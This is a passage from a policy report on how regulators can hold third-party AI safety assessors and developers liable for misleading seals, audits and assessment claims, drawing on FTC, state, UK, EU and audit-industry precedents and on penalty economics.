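If the developer that bought the assessment isn't a sympathetic victim, the agency can build its case around the people who relied on the assessment. If the assessor described its methods on a public website, it made those claims to them directly. If it supplied a seal or advertising copy, it may be liable for giving the developer the means to mislead them. This approach also lets the agency charge the developer.

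According to Fleischaker (2026), in *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later*, the FTC applies the same standards of deception and evidence whether the buyer is a consumer or a sophisticated company. But how a reasonable reader would understand a claim depends on the audience. A hospital's security team might understand that a certificate for an AI management system doesn't show how the model behaves, while a parent who sees the certification logo on a chatbot probably would not.

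A defendant can contest materiality even where it seems easy to show. Christopher Mufarrige, who heads the FTC's consumer protection bureau, told advertising lawyers in March 2026 that many people don't choose products for their privacy, so claims about privacy may be less likely to be material than claims about price (*Prepared Remarks for Venable Advertising Law Symposium*). A developer's lawyers could make the same argument about AI safety. The best evidence against it is usually the assessor's own sales material. An assessor that told developers its seal would win them customers would find it hard to argue that customers didn't care about the seal. Tender documents that require an outside assessment are nearly as good as evidence.

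### Paid seals: ControlScan and TRUSTe

The closest precedents come from the privacy and security seals that websites began to buy in the early years of online shopping.

ControlScan, an Atlanta company, sold website seals with names such as "Verified Secure" and "Privacy Protected". In 2010 the FTC alleged that it had done little or nothing to check many of the sites that displayed them. Some seals showed the current date, which suggested a daily review that never took place. The settlement included a $750,000 judgment against the company, which the FTC suspended because ControlScan could not pay. The founder gave up $102,000. A year later the FTC stopped a cruder scheme called Tested Green, which had sold environmental certificates to more than 100 businesses without testing any of them.

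TRUSTe ran the best-known privacy seal on the internet, and its website said that it recertified every company with a seal once a year. In 2014 the FTC alleged that TRUSTe had skipped that review more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013. TRUSTe paid $200,000 and accepted extra record-keeping duties. Because the case was about a promise to follow a procedure, the FTC never had to argue about whether any particular site protected its users' privacy. An AI agency should also base its cases on promises about procedure where it can.

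The second count in the TRUSTe case concerned outdated descriptions of the company. TRUSTe became a for-profit company in 2008 but kept recertifying clients whose privacy policies still called it a nonprofit. The FTC said this gave the clients the means to deceive their visitors. Commissioner Maureen Ohlhausen dissented from that count because the false sentence was in the clients' policies and TRUSTe had not written anything untrue for them. The later argument about Rytr was similar to hers.

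New York's attorney general brought a case over the quality of assessments as well as their frequency. In 2017 TRUSTe paid the state $100,000 to settle allegations that its scans of children's websites had left out many of the pages where trackers might be found. This is the closest any enforcer has come to penalising an assessor for weak elicitation, and it worked because the state could point to specific pages the scans had missed.

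In a study published in 2011, the economist Benjamin Edelman compared sites that held TRUSTe's seal with several hundred thousand others, using ratings from SiteAdvisor, a service that looked for junk mail, harmful downloads and similar abuses. About 5.4% of the certified sites were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the rest. Sites with a stricter seal from the Better Business Bureau did slightly better than average. Edelman's explanation was adverse selection, meaning that an easily obtained seal appeals most to the sites that most need to reassure visitors.

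TRUSTe could fairly reply that it certified privacy practices, not the absence of junk mail. Even so, the study suggests that an AI regulator with enough data could compare the incident records of products with and without a given seal. The result could help show that the seal misleads the people who rely on it, but it would not prove that the assessor said anything false.

### Demanding the evidence

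Under the substantiation rule, a seller must have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. The rule is often the most useful part of the law for an agency, because the agency can focus on what evidence the seller had when it made the claim rather than on whether the claim is false. How much evidence is reasonable depends on the claim, the product, the harm if the claim is wrong and the cost of checking it. A seller that advertises a particular kind of proof, such as "tests show", must have at least that proof.

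The FTC's case against Workado is the model case for AI. Workado sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and claimed that it was 98% accurate. In tests on general-purpose writing, it was 53% accurate, little better than chance. According to the FTC, the underlying model had learned to classify only academic writing effectively. As Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025) summarises it, the order bars Workado from claiming any level of effectiveness without competent and reliable evidence, and requires it to keep that evidence, email its customers about the settlement and file four annual reports. Workado paid nothing. The lawyers' accounts differ on whether the 53% result came from Workado's own test, but that does not affect liability.

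Workado resembles an assessor more than most AI companies do, because it sold a measurement that buyers could not check. It misled them by advertising a result from one setting as if it applied to all settings, which an assessor could easily do too.

The FTC can compel documents with a civil investigative demand, which works like a subpoena. Its earlier demand to OpenAI, described in Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Investigates Possible ChatGPT Harms*, is a good template because it asked for both sides of the comparison: every public statement about the products' accuracy and capabilities, every disclosure of their limits, and any research into what consumers understood. A demand to an assessor could ask for:

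- every version of its website, seals and sales decks, with dates;
- the contract, invoice, transcripts and drafts for each assessment behind a challenged claim;
- advertising text that it wrote, edited or approved for developers;
- complaints, and messages in which a client or employee questioned the work;
- for each claim, the evidence it held when it first made the claim.

A gap in the response to the last request may be enough on its own to support a case. The agency should send the developer a matching demand on the same day, so that neither party can adjust its files to fit the other's.

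### Choosing the defendant

Under the "means and instrumentalities" doctrine, anyone who gives others the means to mislead the public can be liable, even without speaking to the public directly. It is the natural doctrine to use against an assessor whose seal appears in someone else's advertisement, but the FTC narrowed its use in 2025.

Rytr sold an AI writing assistant that could draft customer reviews, among other things. In 2024 the FTC alleged that the review feature gave users the means to deceive, and Rytr agreed to stop offering it. In December 2025, under new leadership, the agency withdrew its order against Rytr. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* lists situations in which the doctrine may apply and finds that none of them applied to Rytr. Each of those situations has an obvious counterpart among assessors.

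- A supplier gives a seller deceptive marketing material. In a 1963 case the material was a set of price lists for retailers. An assessor does this if it hands over a seal that promises tests it did not run.
- The product is deceptive by its nature. A certificate that anyone can buy without an examination has no honest use. A real but shallow assessment does, so this ground will seldom fit a working assessor.
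- The supplier knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will use the product to deceive. In another 1963 case, a watch company knew from complaints that licensees were using its name to mislead buyers. An assessor is in this position if it sees its narrow test advertised as proof of general safety and goes on supplying reports.

The Rytr order also faults the old complaint for not alleging that anyone had published a false review. A complaint against an assessor should therefore attach the developer's advertisement and show that people saw it. The doctrine would rightly not cover an honest report that a developer later exaggerates without the assessor's knowledge.

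The FTC used the doctrine again five months later in the Active Listening cases. DLA Piper's *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026) describes these as apparently its first use since the Rytr order. Cox Media Group had told small businesses that the Active Listening service could pick up potential customers' conversations through smart devices. According to the FTC, the service actually consisted of email lists resold at a large markup. MindSift and another small firm, 1010 Digital Works, had supplied Cox with the sales language, and MindSift had also written answers for Cox to give sceptical customers.

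The FTC charged Cox with deceiving its customers, and charged the two suppliers with both deception and providing the means for it, so it did not have to decide whether Cox was a victim or an accomplice. The same approach would suit a case in which an assessor and a developer blame each other. All three companies settled without admitting or denying the allegations, according to PPC Land's *Cox Media Group faces 20 years of FTC oversight*, so no judge has ruled on the revived doctrine.

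| What happened | Case against the assessor | Case against the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Assessor invented tests and the developer did not know | Strong, for deceiving the developer and for supplying the means to deceive others | Possible, since intent is irrelevant, but an order to correct the claim may be enough |
| Assessor invented tests and the developer knew | Strong, for supplying the means | Strong |
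| Assessor tested briefly and hid it | Good, if readers would expect longer tests | Good if the developer set the time limit, weaker otherwise |
| Assessor reported honestly and the developer exaggerated | Weak, unless the assessor approved the wording or knew and carried on | Strong |

The assessor's legal form can determine who is able to bring the case. The exemption for nonprofits probably keeps the FTC from suing METR or Transluce over a misleading report, although the FTC could sue a developer that misused one. State attorneys general usually have broader jurisdiction.

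Section 5 also bans unfair practices, and an agency might use that ban against an assessor that made no clear claim but did careless work. It would have to show that the work caused, or was likely to cause, substantial injury that people could not reasonably avoid and that was not outweighed by benefits. People who rely on an assessment can't see that the work was careless, which helps show that they could not reasonably have avoided the injury. But in the Rytr order the FTC insisted on concrete allegations of harm, and an agency could make few of those about a bad assessment that has not yet led to an incident.

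### What the FTC will pursue in 2026

The FTC's current leaders oppose restricting AI tools but support punishing lies about them. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told the FTC to review its past orders and set aside any that unduly burden innovation. The FTC has since continued to bring cases over exaggerated AI claims. DLA Piper counted 13 such cases since 2024, and seven of the latest eight involved claims made to other businesses. Air AI, which allegedly misled small businesses about how much they would earn from its conversational software, accepted a proposed order with an $18 million judgment.

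In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement on AI companies that quietly steer their systems' answers away from accuracy. Most of it has little to do with assessors, but one passage is relevant to them. Under that passage, a company may deceive if it misrepresents how likely its system is to give inaccurate answers, according to DiResta (2026), *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation*. A failure rate in an assessment report is a statement about that likelihood. Comments closed on July 31, and the FTC had not said when it would finish the statement, according to PYMNTS's *The FTC Is Coming for AI's Honesty Problem*.

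Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, Noble and Tsukayama (2026) object to the proposal in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* on the grounds that government should not be the arbiter of truth. They want the FTC to stick to its core work of protecting consumers. That work clearly includes a case about whether an assessor ran the tests it advertised. The same objection would arise, probably with good reason, if the case were about whether a model is "really" safe.

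In October the FTC subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, as Curi first reported in *Scoop* (2026) and CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) confirmed. According to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*, the subpoenas cover documents about security incidents and safeguards, along with some marketing materials, and demands to third-party AI companies are to follow. If any of the subpoenaed marketing materials cite outside assessments, the FTC will soon be able to compare the citations with the assessment reports.

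### Choosing the remedy

Stopping the claim is the easy part. Money is harder, because in 2021 the Supreme Court ruled in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* that section 13(b) of the FTC Act, the agency's usual route to refunds for some 40 years, does not authorise them. The FTC's *Testimony of the Federal Trade Commission* (2026) asks Congress to restore the power. For now, an agency case that rests on section 5 alone has these options:

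- Settle, and make payment a term. Cox Media agreed to $880,000 and the two suppliers to $25,000 each. The FTC made the orders final in August, according to MLex's *US FTC finalizes orders with Cox, two other firms* (2026).
- Win a final order before the agency, then sue again in federal court for refunds, and prove there that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent.
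- Find a breach of a specific rule, which allows the FTC to go straight to court for money. Its 2024 rule on reviews, for example, forbids a business to pass off an organisation it controls as a source of independent opinions about its own products. That would catch a developer that set up its own "independent" assessor.
- Bring in a state whose law allows refunds. In April 2026 the FTC and Maryland's attorney general settled with a chain of car dealerships over deceptive prices. More than $75 million in charges may be eligible for refunds, which Maryland will administer.

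It is hard to decide who should get refunds in an assessment case, because the developer paid the assessor's fee, and a developer that knew the assessment was a sham should not get its money back. In the Cox case, the FTC planned to send the money directly to Cox's customers. In an assessment case, that would mean refunding the hospital or parent who bought the product because of the seal, though the assessor's fees may be far too small to cover what they paid.

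Requirements on the assessor's conduct may protect people who rely on its reports more than a monetary payment would. An order could make the assessor withdraw the affected reports and seals, notify every client and, through them, every customer who received a copy, and preserve its transcripts. It could also require an outsider to recheck a sample of the assessor's work for several years, much as the FTC's orders require outside assessments of Facebook. An order like Workado's also deters later misconduct, because each violation can cost up to $53,088. Removing an assessor from a register and private lawsuits are separate sanctions with their own rules.

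### Three defences and how they have fared

Assessors will argue that a rating is an opinion, as credit rating agencies have for decades, with mixed results. The argument has worked best against investors who sued over the rating itself. In 2012 a federal appeals court dismissed claims by Ohio pension funds that had lost hundreds of millions of dollars on highly rated mortgage securities, reasoning that a credit rating is a prediction and not a statement of fact.

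The opinion defence was less successful when the government challenged the agency's statements about how it worked. In 2013 the Justice Department sued S&P for fraud, alleging that it had called its ratings independent and objective while skewing them to keep business. S&P replied that such descriptions were puffery that nobody could rely on. The judge disagreed and let the case proceed because S&P had published specific commitments about how it would avoid conflicts of interest. A number of states sued S&P under their consumer-protection laws on similar grounds. In 2015 S&P settled for $1.375 billion, split between the federal government and 19 states and the District of Columbia. It admitted no violation of law but acknowledged that concern for its relations with bond issuers had influenced when it updated a rating model. Because of the settlement, no jury ruled on the opinion defence.

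In 2014 the Full Federal Court of Australia upheld a finding that S&P had misled local councils by giving its top rating to a complicated product that they bought and that soon lost most of its value. The court reasoned that a rating implies that the agency has reasonable grounds for it and has taken reasonable care. The US Supreme Court reached a narrower but related conclusion in *Omnicare* (2015), a securities case. It held that a sincere opinion can mislead if the speaker omits facts about how the opinion was formed, when a reasonable investor would expect to know them. If an assessor writes "in our view the model poses low risk" after four days of testing, the length of the testing could be such a fact.

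The next defence is that the report disclosed its limits. This is a good defence for the assessor if the limits appeared beside the conclusion and the relying party saw both. It is a poor one for a developer that put "independently verified" on its home page and the exclusions on page 40 of a confidential report. In 2026 a federal appeals court found that the payments company Corpay had broken section 5, in part because it had not adequately disclosed that customers might not get an advertised fuel discount. In its proposed statement on AI, the FTC likewise takes the position that a company cannot cure a misleading impression in its terms of service. Cox and its suppliers had claimed that people "opted in" to eavesdropping by accepting their apps' terms, but the FTC said that clicking through mandatory terms is not opt-in consent.

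The hardest defence to overcome is that the science is unsettled, but courts have found a workable way to limit it. In *ONY v. Cornerstone*, a 2013 dispute between two makers of drugs for premature babies, a federal appeals court held that a scientific article's conclusions on a disputed question could not be false advertising if the article accurately described its data and methods. The court did not rule out claims over fabricated data. Two years later, another appeals court upheld most of the FTC's case against POM Wonderful, a juice company that had promoted favourable medical studies and left out unfavourable ones.

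An honest assessor whose test later proves inadequate should therefore be safe if it said what the test was. The defence does not help an assessor that misdescribed the work or reported only its better runs. Crowell & Moring observe that the standard for reliable evidence about AI performance is still developing. This gives an agency another reason to choose cases over a missing date, transcript or number.

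### State law

State attorneys general can act where the FTC can't or won't. Cleary Gottlieb's *State Attorneys General Increase Investigations in Response to Perceived Federal Gaps* (2026) reports that many are filling gaps left by federal agencies, and Troutman's *Privacy, Security and AI Enforcement Report* (2026) draws on 307 state enforcement actions up to April. In October, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer-protection law.

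California's Unfair Competition Law bans any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice. A practice is fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public. Because "unlawful" covers violations of other statutes, a breach of AB 1405 could probably also count as unfair competition once that law applies. The attorney general and local prosecutors can seek up to $2,500 per violation, so the total could be large if each customer who saw a misleading seal counts as a separate violation. Another California provision lets them demand the evidence behind a factual claim in consumer advertising, if they ask within a year of the claim's last appearance.

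Pieces Technologies sold hospitals a system that summarised patients' records, and advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. In 2024 the Texas attorney general alleged that this figure was probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid nothing, but agreed either to explain how it defines and calculates any such figure or to have an independent auditor substantiate it. The settlement thus lets the company use an outside assessment to support a doubtful claim, which works only if someone oversees the assessor.

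A competitor can also complain to the National Advertising Division, an industry body that reviews advertising claims and has criticised AI sellers that lacked objective evidence for theirs. For example, an assessor could challenge a rival that advertises tests it does not run. The division's decisions have no legal force, but they are public.

### The United Kingdom and the European Union

British law has separate rules for misleading consumers and misleading businesses, and the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 protects consumers. It bans some practices outright, including displaying a trust mark without authorisation and falsely claiming that a public or private body has approved a product. The regulator need not show that anyone would have chosen differently without these practices. The act also covers traders who promote someone else's product to consumers, so it probably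 applies to an assessor whose seal appears on a chatbot for families. The Competition and Markets Authority can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

If the people misled were hospital buyers, the relevant law is the Business Protection from Misleading Marketing Regulations 2008, which ban advertising that deceives traders and is likely to affect their decisions. Enforcers must prosecute or ask a court for an injunction, because the authority can impose fines only to protect consumers. Enforcement in Britain is therefore slower against an assessor that sells only to businesses and whose reports only businesses read. An agency should check early whether the claim also reached the public.

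The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive has the same bans on unauthorised trust marks and false claims of approval. They cover a developer that copies a logo it was never awarded, but not a seal that an assessor awarded after a worthless test. In that case, the enforcer has to prove that the seal misled the average consumer. Since September 27, 2026, stricter rules have required labels about environmental or social characteristics to be based on a certification scheme with independent monitoring or to come from a public authority. A seal for "ethical" AI might fall under these rules, but a plain safety seal probably doesn't.

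Some national courts have gone further. In a 2016 case about a hair-removal device advertised with test seals, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that the retailer must at least tell buyers where to find the criteria behind a seal. Applied to AI, that would require a developer to link to the scope of the assessment it advertises. A separate directive protects businesses from misleading advertising, but leaves enforcement largely to national law. Many developers of high-risk AI will be able to apply the CE mark after assessing themselves, and presenting the mark as an outsider's approval would then be misleading.

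### A complaint against an assessor, element by element

The following complaint is invented, and borrows its structure from the FTC's complaint against MindSift. It begins with the respondent and its trade:

> Assessor B is a for-profit company. Since January 2026 it has sold the "Family Safe AI" seal to chatbot makers for $6,000 a year.

Assessor B falls under the FTC Act because it is a for-profit company. Its yearly fee shows that it engages in commerce and that it earns more by renewing seals than by withdrawing them.

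> Assessor B states on its website, "We test every certified chatbot every month," and "Certified chatbots give dangerous advice in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations."

These are express claims to the public, so the agency doesn't need to argue about what a logo implies. The claim of monthly testing is about conduct, while the failure rate is a measurement that needs substantiation.

> Sixty chatbots held the seal throughout 2026, so 720 monthly tests were due. Assessor B has records of 45. For most of the chatbots, its only evidence about dangerous advice is a single test of 150 conversations.

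The first half of the case uses a count to prove falsity. The second half shows that Assessor B had no basis for the failure rate, not that the rate is wrong. Even 150 conversations without a failure would support only a claim of fewer than about 1 in 50. Assessor B may say that the science of testing chatbots is unsettled, but no school of thought would derive its claimed rate from 150 conversations.

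> Parents choosing a chatbot for a child were likely to rely on these statements. Assessor B told prospective clients that its seal "turns worried parents into subscribers".

This paragraph identifies the audience and uses the seller's own words to show that the claim mattered to them. A survey of parents would strengthen it.

> Assessor B gave its clients the seal and the sentence "Independently tested every month" to use in their advertising. At least 40 clients published it. In March 2026 one client asked whether the monthly tests were taking place. Assessor B drafted a reply for the client to send to parents, saying that the tests were taking place.

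The count for supplying others with the means to deceive rests on deceptive marketing material, the ground that survived the Rytr order. The March exchange adds evidence of knowledge, and the 40 published advertisements provide the link that the Rytr complaint lacked. The client that asked the question should probably become a second respondent if it sent the reply without seeing any test results, but the other clients may have believed what they were told.

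> The Commission seeks an order requiring Assessor B to stop making these claims, withdraw the seal from every chatbot it has not tested as promised, keep all test records for ten years, and pay for refunds to subscribers. The order would also have Assessor B notify its clients and require them to notify subscribers.

The refunds depend on a settlement, a second lawsuit or a state joining the case. If Assessor B has spent its fees, the agency should give up the refunds in exchange for a quick withdrawal of the seal, because parents will keep relying on the seal until the case ends.

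## Sanctions, liability and the protection of honest assessors

A consumer-protection case can take years and may end without correcting a report that people still use. Regulators therefore need sanctions that apply directly to assessors, and each sanction affects different people.

| Sanction | What it achieves | Who bears the cost | Who can impose it on an AI assessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction or withdrawal of a report | Stops people relying on it | The assessor, in reputation, and the developer, which loses the report | The FTC, by order; perhaps California from 2029 |
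| Repeat assessment at the assessor's cost | Replaces the bad finding | The assessor, if it has the money | The FTC, by settlement; perhaps California |
| Suspension | Stops new work during an investigation | The assessor, and clients who must wait | California, for IVOs; EU national authorities, for notified bodies |
| Removal or loss of licence | Ends the regulated business | The assessor's staff, and clients who need a replacement | California; EU national authorities |
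| Ban on an individual | Stops that person from starting again under a new name | The person responsible | The SEC and state accountancy boards, for accountants |
| Fine | Takes away the gain | The owners, or a nonprofit's donors | EU national authorities, for notified bodies |
| Criminal charge | Punishes deliberate lying | The people charged, plus innocent staff if prosecutors charge the firm | Prosecutors, under general fraud law |

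Almost every case should require a correction, as under consumer law, but charges against a whole firm should be rare. In 2002 prosecutors charged the accounting firm Arthur Andersen with obstructing justice after its staff shredded documents about Enron. The firm, which had about 85,000 employees, collapsed before the Supreme Court overturned its conviction in 2005.

### What the new laws let a regulator do to an assessor

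Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a "large frontier developer" can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones if it skips the audit, misleads people about catastrophic risk, withholds a required document, fails to report an incident or breaks its own safety framework. The penalty section does not mention the auditor. The state could perhaps fine a developer for hiring an auditor without the "demonstrated competence" that the act requires, but the developer would then pay for the auditor's failings, even if the auditor had deceived it.

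The fines are also small. The act covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million, or about $1.4 million a day, so even the smallest of them takes in more in a day than the largest fine for a first violation. Only the attorney general can sue under the act, as Latham & Watkins note, although other state laws on fraud still apply.

The only sanctions in California's AB 1405 are removal from the register and referral to the attorney general or another enforcement authority. According to the text that CalMatters reproduces, the agency can't fine an auditor, ban an individual or order a second audit. Removal also doesn't affect a firm that never registered, so the state would have to pursue such a firm under its general unfair competition law.

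The agency decides how a registered auditor may "cure" a violation to avoid removal. A regulation could say that an auditor cures a false report by withdrawing it, telling everyone who received it and paying another registered auditor to repeat the work. An auditor that refused would lose its registration. This would give the agency two useful remedies without a new statute, though an auditor might argue in court that the word "cure" doesn't cover these requirements.

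The FRONTIER Act, which LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists as pending in a House committee, relies almost entirely on taking away an IVO's licence. Under the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, the Commerce Department would have to revoke the licence if it found that:

- the plan the IVO submitted to get its licence was materially misleading;
- the IVO departed from that plan in a way that seriously weakened its work;
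- the IVO had lost its independence from the AI industry;
- new technology had made its methods obsolete;
- it had broken its other duties under the bill's section on verification;
- models it had verified did not keep catastrophic risk to an acceptable level.

An IVO could avoid losing its licence on the last ground by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to carry out. This rewards assessors for putting bad news in writing. Fathom, an organisation that supports the bill, praises the power to revoke a licence when a verifier's work "does not hold up in the field". But an IVO could test carefully, miss a danger that nobody knew how to find, and still lose its licence, because the test is whether the models turned out to be safe enough, and the bill has no exception for careful work.

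The bill also forbids an IVO to knowingly make a material misrepresentation or omission, but its fines of up to $1 million a day apply only to developers. An IVO that lied would lose its licence and could face prosecution, since lying to a federal agency is already a crime. The IVO's lead partner would have to personally certify that each report was accurate, so prosecutors would know whom to charge. The department could also order a new assessment to check an earlier one, but the bill doesn't make the first assessor pay for it.

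If Congress passed the bill, states could no longer impose new third-party auditing obligations on developers. Illinois's audit duty and the fines that enforce it would probably lapse. California's register might survive because its rules apply to auditors rather than developers.

The EU AI Act is the only one of these laws that allows assessors to be fined. According to Mishcon de Reya, the maximum fine for breaches by notified bodies is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A certifier with a turnover of €2 billion could face a fine of €60 million. For small companies the lower figure applies, so one with a turnover of €5 million could be fined at most €150,000. EU countries set their own detailed rules within these limits. The fines do not apply to assessors of frontier models, because notified bodies do not assess general-purpose models under the act.

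### Shutting a firm: BF Borgers

On May 3, 2024, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, shut down most of the accounting firm BF Borgers's business in a day. According to the SEC (2024), 369 companies used the firm's work in their public filings between January 2021 and June 2023, and at least 75% of those filings contained audits or reviews that did not meet professional standards. On the instructions of the owner, Benjamin Borgers, staff had copied the previous period's working papers and changed the dates. The papers also described planning meetings that never took place. The law firm Debevoise (2024) adds that one employee had entered the electronic sign-offs of a partner, a quality reviewer and a staff auditor within seconds of one another.

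The firm agreed to pay $12 million and its owner $2 million, without admitting or denying the findings. The combined penalties come to less than $9,400 for each of the more than 1,500 filings involved. The SEC also permanently suspended both from auditing public companies, which probably hurt them more than the fines.

The SEC's *Staff Statement on Issuer Disclosure and Reporting Obligations* (2024) told BF Borgers' clients that no filing made from that day on could contain the firm's work. A new auditor had to audit every year shown in a new annual report, including years BF Borgers had already audited. Companies did not automatically have to amend older filings, but were to consider whether they needed to.

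This was a practical compromise, since hundreds of companies could not have replaced several years of audits at once, but many still struggled. BF Borgers had been the second-largest auditor of companies traded over the counter (outside the main exchanges), according to Bloomberg Tax's *Trump Media Auditor’s End Puts Corporate Clients in Market Void* (2024). Its largest client, Trump Media, soon found a new auditor. The chief executive of a smaller client told Bloomberg Law that he had interviewed ten candidates and all quoted two to three times the old fee. Other auditors were wary of taking on clients linked to a fraud. The SEC later gave some of the clients 30 extra days to file a quarterly report, instead of the usual five, according to CFO Brew's *SEC creates special filing extension for clients of ‘sham audit mill’* (2024).

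The clients may also have to defend themselves in court. Debevoise points out that investors can sue a company over false statements in a share offering without proving that the company knew they were false. Yet the SEC's order described no warning signs that the clients could have seen, because the evidence was in working papers that clients don't normally receive.

Ho (2024) reports in *SEC Issues Staff Statement to Assist Companies Affected by Permanent Bar* that inspectors found faults in 89% of the BF Borgers audits they checked in 2019, and in all of those they checked in 2021 and 2022. Temporarily banning the firm from taking new clients after the 2019 inspection would have left fewer companies without an auditor in 2024.

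An AI regulator that shuts down an assessor should first secure its files, because they are the only way to tell its sound reports from its worthless ones. It should then publish a list of the affected reports, immediately withdraw those with no supporting evidence, and give developers a deadline to replace the others, starting with reports on systems that could cause deaths. The assessor will probably be unable to pay for the new work, so the law should let the regulator spend any fine on it. If the assessor tests frontier models, there may be no other assessor available to take over, and the regulator may do better to keep the organisation running under a supervisor while removing the people responsible for its failures.

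### Liability to people who relied on a report

The longest test of an assessor's liability to people it has no contract with began in March 2010, when French inspectors found that Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) was filling breast implants with cheap industrial silicone. Hundreds of thousands of women worldwide had received PIP implants. The company went into liquidation within weeks, and a French court later sentenced its founder, Jean-Claude Mas, to four years in prison for fraud. Injured women were unlikely to collect from a bankrupt company, so many sued TÜV Rheinland, the German notified body that had approved PIP's quality system.

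TÜV Rheinland said that PIP had deceived it too. Its inspectors had visited the factory eight times, always with advance notice, and PIP hid the industrial gel before they arrived. A German patient, Elisabeth Schmitt, argued that the invoices and delivery notes would have exposed the fraud if TÜV Rheinland had checked them. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in her case that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine a manufacturer's business records. But once it had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements, it had to take all the steps necessary to find out whether it did. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then dismissed her claim.

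In 2020, in a case brought by a health insurer, the same German court accepted that patients can have a claim against a notified body that culpably breaches its duties. In France, a commercial court in Toulon held TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, an appeal court reversed the decision in 2015, and the highest civil court revived the claims in 2018. The Paris Court of Appeal found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021, but arguments about which women qualified for compensation, and for how much, continued after that.

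This record gives little reason to hope that lawsuits will discipline assessors. The Paris ruling came eleven years after the fraud was discovered, and the result depended on the country and on what the rules at the time required the certifier to check. But the litigation helped change those rules, and EU law now requires notified bodies to audit medical device makers unannounced at least once every five years. An AI law should likewise list what an assessor must examine, such as the developer's server records, so that a court doesn't have to work it out years later.

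American courts limit claims by people whose only loss was money. In California's leading case, *Bily v. Arthur Young* (1992), investors sued an auditor over a computer company's accounts. The state's Supreme Court held that generally only the client can sue an auditor for ordinary negligence. Outsiders can sue over a careless misstatement if the auditor meant to influence them, and deliberate fraud opens the auditor to wider claims. A hospital that relied on a careless AI assessment would therefore have to show that the assessor meant to influence hospital buyers. Assessors can weaken that argument by printing "for the developer's use only" on a report. Regulators should not accept those words when the assessor knows the developer will publish the report.

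People with physical injuries have a better chance. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a California appeal court let a woman who had slipped in new shoes sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping*, whose seal had appeared in the shoes' advertising, even though she had never dealt with the publisher. The court reasoned that a business that endorses a product to increase the product's sales must take ordinary care. A paid safety seal on a chatbot is a close parallel.

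### What a report does for the developer in court

Developers may value an assessment mainly as evidence for later lawsuits. California's legislature twice changed how strong that evidence would be under SB 813, and CalMatters reproduces the bill digests that record each version.

- An early version made certification an affirmative defence. A developer sued for an injury or for property damage could have defeated the claim by proving that an approved private body had certified the model when the harm occurred.
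- A later version created a rebuttable presumption that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care. The injured person would have had to produce evidence to overcome it.
- Under the enacted law, an audit that follows a standard identified under the act is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. A jury can hear about the audit and give it as much or as little weight as it likes.

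The enacted wording changes little, because American courts already tend to treat compliance with an industry's standards as evidence of care but not proof. If an audit found a serious fault and the developer released the model anyway, an injured person's lawyer would also want to use the audit as evidence against the developer.

The earlier versions would have given developers a strong reason to prefer lenient assessors. Suppose a presumption of reasonable care would cut a developer's expected losses in injury cases by $4 million a year, and that a strict assessor passes 60% of models like this developer's while a lenient one passes 95%. Choosing the lenient assessor raises the chance of passing by 35 percentage points, which is worth $1.4 million a year. The developer would gain this even if the lenient assessor learned nothing about the model's safety, because the presumption depends on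 the certificate and not on the quality of the test.

Something similar happened with bond ratings. The law professor Frank Partnoy argued in 1999 that rating agencies owed their success more to financial rules that favored highly rated bonds than to the accuracy of their ratings. In 2010 Congress told federal agencies to remove references to ratings from their rules.

Supporters of a shield reasonably reply that few developers will volunteer for a thorough assessment if the results can only be used against them. A legislature that accepts this could offer a weak presumption, provided that the state chooses the assessor, the developer gives full access, and the protection ends when the developer changes the model. If the state did not choose the assessor, the other two conditions would leave most of the $1.4 million incentive in place.

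### How large a penalty must be

The economist Gary Becker set out the standard reasoning about penalties in 1968. If a lenient report earns the assessor a gain G, and the chance of detection is p, then a penalty deters a calculating assessor only if it is greater than G ÷ p.

Suppose the gain is $200,000, perhaps the profit on the client's next few contracts. If the chance of detection is 5%, the penalty must be more than $4 million. If the chance is 30%, a penalty of about $667,000 is enough. Better detection thus lets a regulator use fines that a small firm might be able to pay.

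A firm that is caught may also lose future work. If that loss is worth L, the fine needs to exceed only G ÷ p − L. With L at $1.5 million, the necessary fine falls to $2.5 million at 5% detection. At 30%, no fine is needed, because the expected loss of business outweighs the gain. But L may be close to zero in a voluntary market, where some developers would be happy to hire an assessor known for leniency. Removal from a register or loss of a licence makes the loss much more certain.

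A firm also can't pay more than it has. If an assessor has $1 million in assets and no future work to lose, a $4 million fine deters it no more than a $1 million fine. The regulator would need a detection rate above 20% to make leniency unprofitable, or above 8% if the firm also stood to lose $1.5 million in future work. An owner who can close the firm and open another has less to lose, so bans on individuals are important when regulating small firms.

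Reviewing all of an assessor's files after one bad finding also greatly reduces the penalty needed for deterrence. If an assessor gains $2 million from ten lenient reports, and each has an independent 5% chance of detection, the regulator has a 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%, chance of catching at least one. If catching one always leads to the discovery of the other nine, a total penalty of about $5 million, or $500,000 a report, is enough to offset the gain. Without the full review, the penalty would have to be $4 million for each report caught.

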